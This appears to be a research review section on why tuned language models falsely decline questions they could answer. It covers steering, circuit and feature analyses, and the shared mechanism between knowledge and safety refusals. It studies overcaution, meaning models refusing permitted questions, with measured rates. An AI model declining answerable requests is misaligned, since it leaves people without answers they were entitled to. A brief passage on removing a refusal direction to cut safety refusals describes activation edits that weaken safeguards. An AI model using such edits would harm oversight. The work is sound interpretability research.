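A model that abstains poorly on new kinds of questions may still have useful information about whether it can answer them. Davidov and colleagues trained their estimator of success on school mathematics and tested it on competition problems, then did the reverse. In both directions, it beat every other method they compared and came close to an estimator trained on the same kind of problem as the test. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained on TriviaQA also improved the choice of answers on Natural Questions. These results suggest that a signal of likely success can carry over to new questions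 better than trained abstention does, although mathematics problems of different difficulty are fairly similar, as are the two sets of trivia.

### How to test what the model has learned

To test whether topic and style act as cues, researchers could train one model on data in which neither predicts the label. Each type of question, such as birthplaces or citizenship, would have equal numbers of known and unknown examples. A second model would train on the same number of questions, with the same overall share of "I don't know" targets but with labels unbalanced across types. If the first model made fewer false abstentions on new types of question, the second had probably been relying on topic or style.

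The test should change one thing at a time. Researchers could ask about the same facts in open and multiple-choice form, with and without documents, and with and without an invitation to abstain. They would need to run a forced-answer test in each condition, because a model may be able to answer a question in one form but not another. They should also give the untuned model the same prompts.

A more direct test would teach the model new facts after it has learned to abstain. Researchers could take 1,000 questions that the model declines and can't answer, and teach it the missing facts for half of them through ordinary text rather than questions and answers. They would then force it to answer to check which facts it had learned. If abstention depends on what the model has learned, it should start answering questions about those facts when it is free to abstain, and keep declining the rest.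 If abstention depends on topic, style or wording, the model should treat both halves alike, because those cues would be the same in each.

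## What inside the model makes it decline a question it can answer?

A tuned model may decline a question it could answer for either of two reasons. It may still have the answer, and an internal signal that it has it, but now require too strong a signal before it answers. Lowering that threshold or making a small change inside the model should then bring the answers back. Alternatively, tuning may have blurred the signal, so that known and unknown questions look alike inside the model. In that case, no threshold could recover the lost answers without also letting through more wrong ones.

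A model can still have the answers after tuning. Che and colleagues' collapsed models got nearly all of their answerable questions right when forced to answer. It is less certain that the internal signal separating known from unknown questions survives, because it is weak for some questions even before tuning. An and colleagues found questions for which a probe could barely distinguish known from unknown, and *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* found unknown questions that the model represents almost exactly like known ones.

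### Reading and changing activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a question is answerable, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

To test for an effect on behaviour, researchers change the activations and watch what the model does. A common method, called steering, starts from a difference of averages:

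*d* = average activations on questions to decline − average activations on questions to answer.

They then add a multiple of *d* to the activations while the model processes a new question. This should make the model decline more often, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect. As a control, they usually add a random vector of the same size, since any large disturbance might change the response.

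Itai and colleagues calculated such a direction for Qwen3-4B from 64 of their matched pairs of questions about real and fictional entities. Adding it in the middle layers made the model decline more answerable questions, while adding random directions had no effect. Subtracting it made the model answer more questions about fictional entities. But without intervention, the model declined too few answerable questions to test whether subtraction corrects false abstention.

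Steering also affects some questions much more than others. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters toward "unknown" on PopQA questions. They sampled five extra answers to each question to separate errors that the model rarely repeated from errors that it repeated at least four times. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on the rarely repeated errors, but by only 2 to 5 points on the others. They also tried steering only the questions that a probe had flagged as unknown. This protected correct answers, but only one of the three models met their preset standard of keeping at least 80% of the extra abstentions on rarely repeated errors and at most half of the false abstentions.

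### A default that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) is the best-known account of how a model decides to abstain. The researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku on a small number of prompts. They broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, and followed how some features strengthen or weaken others.

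Researchers found that one language model declines questions by default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user asks a question. If the question names someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. An invented name, Michael Batkin, doesn't activate the "known entity" features, so the model declines.

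When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model consistently claimed that he plays chess. Suppressing those features on the Jordan question, which is closer to a false abstention, sometimes made the model answer with a word such as "Hypothetical" instead of naming his sport. However, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline, and the interventions that worked often pushed features far beyond their normal values.

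This mechanism suggests that training could cause over-abstention by strengthening the default or by weakening the features that switch it off. Either change would affect less familiar names first. The mechanism also suggests why a model can be wrong in both directions. Recognising a name is not the same as knowing the requested fact, so a model may recognise a researcher's name and invent a paper, or fail to recognise a name and decline a question about a fact it has stored.

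These are case studies, so they do not measure how often the model declines questions it can answer. The researchers also did not compare the model before and after abstention training. Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that understanding each prompt takes a few hours of human work.

### Do models normally use these features?

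A very strong intervention may change a model's behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on a published pair of known-entity and unknown-entity features in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Strong steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention on questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. When they set the feature to a high value within its natural range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

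The known-entity feature did no better. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used an entity's common name than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Copying all of the activations at one point from the common-name question into the alias question recovered nearly all of this difference, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it. A single feature can therefore correlate with familiarity without carrying the information the model needs to answer.

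Che and Li also tested the broader difference-of-averages direction, this time by swapping values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. The results differed sharply between models. The table shows their published fractions as percentage points.

| Model | Normal gap in abstention between unknown and known entities | Rise when known questions get the "unknown" value | Fall when unknown questions get the "known" value |
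|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | about 40 | about 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28 | about 7 | about 17 |

In Llama, changing this one value made the model decline many questions about entities it knew, but the reverse change on questions about unknown entities restored very few answers. So reversing an intervention that produces false abstentions will not necessarily remove them. One explanation is that other parts of the model carry the same information. The swap also affected only one layer and one token. In a test with safety refusals, editing a single location lowered the refusal rate by 5 or 6 percentage points, while removing the direction from every layer and token lowered it by 45.

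### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that affect the decision, instead of a single feature or direction. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families. Just before a model starts its response, they compared the scores it gives to possible first tokens:

margin = highest score for a token that begins an answer − highest score for a token that begins an abstention.

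A positive margin predicts an answer and a negative one an abstention. The prediction matched the full response 97.6% of the time.

They then attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward block, the two kinds of component that make up each layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure first to open all the gates and then to close them. A component counts as promoting answers if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. These two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components. The components that promote answers tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstention.

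Amplifying each group changed both kinds of error. The first three rows of the table show averages over the models. The last row is for a separate small classifier that reads the same components and makes the decision itself. Its guessing rate is calculated from its accuracy, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Version | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
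|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Answer-promoting components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |
| Separate classifier | 12.7% | about 25% |

Amplification reduced false abstentions by 11 percentage points but increased unsupported answers by 12. Under the bell-curve assumption from earlier sections, the estimated AUROC is 0.76 to 0.77 in each of the first three rows. The intervention therefore changed the model's threshold for answering but did not make it better at telling which questions it could answer.

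The classifier reduced both errors, so the components contain information that the model's own decision doesn't use. The classifier that used the circuit was right 81% of the time, while one of the same size that used randomly chosen components was right about 69% of the time, the same as the unchanged models. The circuit classifier also beat the models' own decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two question sets it had not trained on. This agrees with the evidence that a good confidence filter can match tuned abstention.

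Other results complicate the division into two groups. Removing the answer-promoting components mostly made the models answer more, the opposite of the expected effect: 31.7% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering, and 3.4% changed the other way. It also lowered AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing random components. The answer-promoting components seem to help the model distinguish the questions as well as push it to answer.

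Nguyen and colleagues repeated the classifier result on models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, which is far from enough to show that the largest released models work this way. Their labels also don't account for what each model knows, so a recovered attempt counts as a success even if the answer is wrong. They did not tune any of the models to abstain, so the study shows that released models contain unused information, but not whether refusal-aware tuning preserves it.

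### Do abstention and safety refusal share a mechanism?

If knowledge-based and safety-based refusals depend on the same internal direction, training one could increase the other. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* tests this with 213 sets of four similar requests. One set might ask for the phone numbers of a fictional character, a neighbour, a national library and a building's management office. The model should decline the first for lack of knowledge and the second for privacy, and answer the other two.

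The researchers calculated one direction for each kind of refusal in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, before and after tuning. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). They differed markedly only in the last layers, which favoured words about uncertainty for one kind of refusal and words about law or privacy for the other.

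The overlap between safety refusals and responses to unknown requests is uneven. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals also separated unknown from answerable requests with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on unknown requests was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety, where guessing would give 50%. Adding either direction made the models decline requests they had previously answered. Random directions served as a control. The effect was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma.

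Their tuning experiments are a more practical test. They used CRaFT for unknown questions and, for safety, a separate dataset that also teaches models not to refuse harmless requests. The table shows the TriviaQA results as percentages of all questions.

| Tuning | Llama: correct | Llama: declined | Qwen: correct | Qwen: declined | Gemma: correct | Gemma: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 17.2 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 68.2 | 12.2 |
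| Knowledge only | 51.6 | 39.7 | 43.8 | 45.2 | 53.3 | 37.5 |
| Safety only | 48.5 | 32.3 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 41.9 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 43.6 | 67.5 | 23.7 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2 | 49.5 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 44.9 |

Safety tuning alone made all three models decline many more trivia questions, as we would expect from a shared mechanism. Safety tuning followed by knowledge tuning gave the fewest correct answers for Llama and Gemma. That order also lowered MMLU scores by 8 to 16 points. When knowledge tuning came first, MMLU scores stayed within 2 points of the original or rose.

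The fourth row also suggests that false abstention can be at least partly reversed. Knowledge tuning cut Gemma's correct answers by 15 points. Safety tuning then restored 14 of those points, while wrong answers fell slightly. Safety examples are unlikely to have taught the model trivia, so it had probably kept most of those answers and was declining to give them. Llama recovered about half of its loss, but its wrong answers also rose by 3 points. On Natural Questions, safety tuning raised Llama's correct answers by 6 points and its wrong answers by 14.

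A shared direction doesn't explain why safety tuning increases abstention when it comes first and reduces it when it comes second. The researchers suggest that starting with safety suppresses responses in general. The examples of harmless requests may also have counteracted the earlier training, but the study doesn't test this separately. It reports one result for each version of each model, and large released models are trained with a mix of many more stages, so the best order in this study may not be the best for those models.

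### Refusing and answering in one response

A model can also decline and answer in the same response. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on 900 questions, all asking for something the image could not establish. Without special instructions, the original models refused 14% to 35% of the questions. Supervised tuning raised this to between 88% and 95%, but many of the responses combined a refusal with an attempted answer. These mixed responses reached 31% in one model after supervised tuning and 33% after a form of preference optimization, compared with at most 5% in the original models.

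These responses suggest that tuning can teach a model to produce the words of a refusal without stopping the process that produces an answer. This is consistent with a fault in the decision step. But none of the questions had a supported answer, so the attempts were guesses and don't show that the models had kept any knowledge.

The researchers also steered the original models, using a direction calculated from questions that each model had answered or refused by itself. Refusals rose by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points, depending on the model and instructions. In the two conditions with controls, the effect was 4.9 to 11.9 points larger than with a random direction or one calculated from shuffled labels.

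The steered models refused none of 704 requests to describe an image, and their accuracy on a general test of image understanding changed by less than half a point. But the description requests are too easy to reveal much about false abstention, since even tuned models that refused about 95% of the unanswerable questions refused none of the similar requests they were given. Suresh and colleagues did not try subtracting the direction from the tuned models to test whether this would reverse their refusals.

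### Does the signal survive tuning?

Few studies measure the internal signal both before and after abstention training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* does, and the probe's accuracy at separating unknown from answerable requests hardly changed, staying at about 95% to 96% in all three models. But the researchers kept only requests that every model, tuned or untuned, answered or declined as intended, which removed all the false abstentions. The unknown requests were also mostly about things that don't exist. The signal could stay strong in such clear cases and still weaken for facts the model has only partly learned.

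Evidence from other kinds of training also suggests that the signal can outlast a change in behaviour. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) examines the opposite failure, in which models fine-tuned for a specialist subject stop admitting when they don't know something. It attributes this to damage to the models' ability to express what they know about their limits, not to a loss of that knowledge. Returning selected neurons to their earlier values restored much of the lost honesty. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy training made some confidence measures less informative, while a probe refitted after the training held up better. The signal may therefore change form without disappearing, and using a probe fitted only before tuning could make a changed signal look like a lost one.

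To settle the question, researchers would measure forced-answer accuracy and the strength of the internal signal on the same questions, before and after tuning. They would need ordinary factual questions, including borderline ones, and several forced answers to each. They would test two probes on the tuned model, the original one and one refitted on separate questions. The possible results have different implications:

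| Forced-answer accuracy after tuning | Internal signal after tuning | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The original probe still works | The decision step is too cautious |
| Unchanged | Only the refitted probe works | The signal has changed form, and the decision step may not have adapted |
| Unchanged | Neither probe works well | The model has the answers but can no longer tell which ones to trust |
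| Lower | Any of these | Tuning has damaged the model's ability to answer |

The comparison should include question types the probes were not trained on and a model tuned without "I don't know" targets. If a linear probe fails to find the signal, the model might still store it in a nonlinear form.

As a last step, researchers would try to reverse the false abstentions by adjusting the tuned model's activations within the range they take on ordinary questions. They would then count the correct and wrong answers that replace refusals. If the fault lies in the decision step, the recovered answers should be about as accurate as the original model's answers to questions with an equally strong signal. Outside researchers can run this experiment on models with public weights, but for the largest commercial models, only the developers have access to the activations and to the versions from before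 abstention training.
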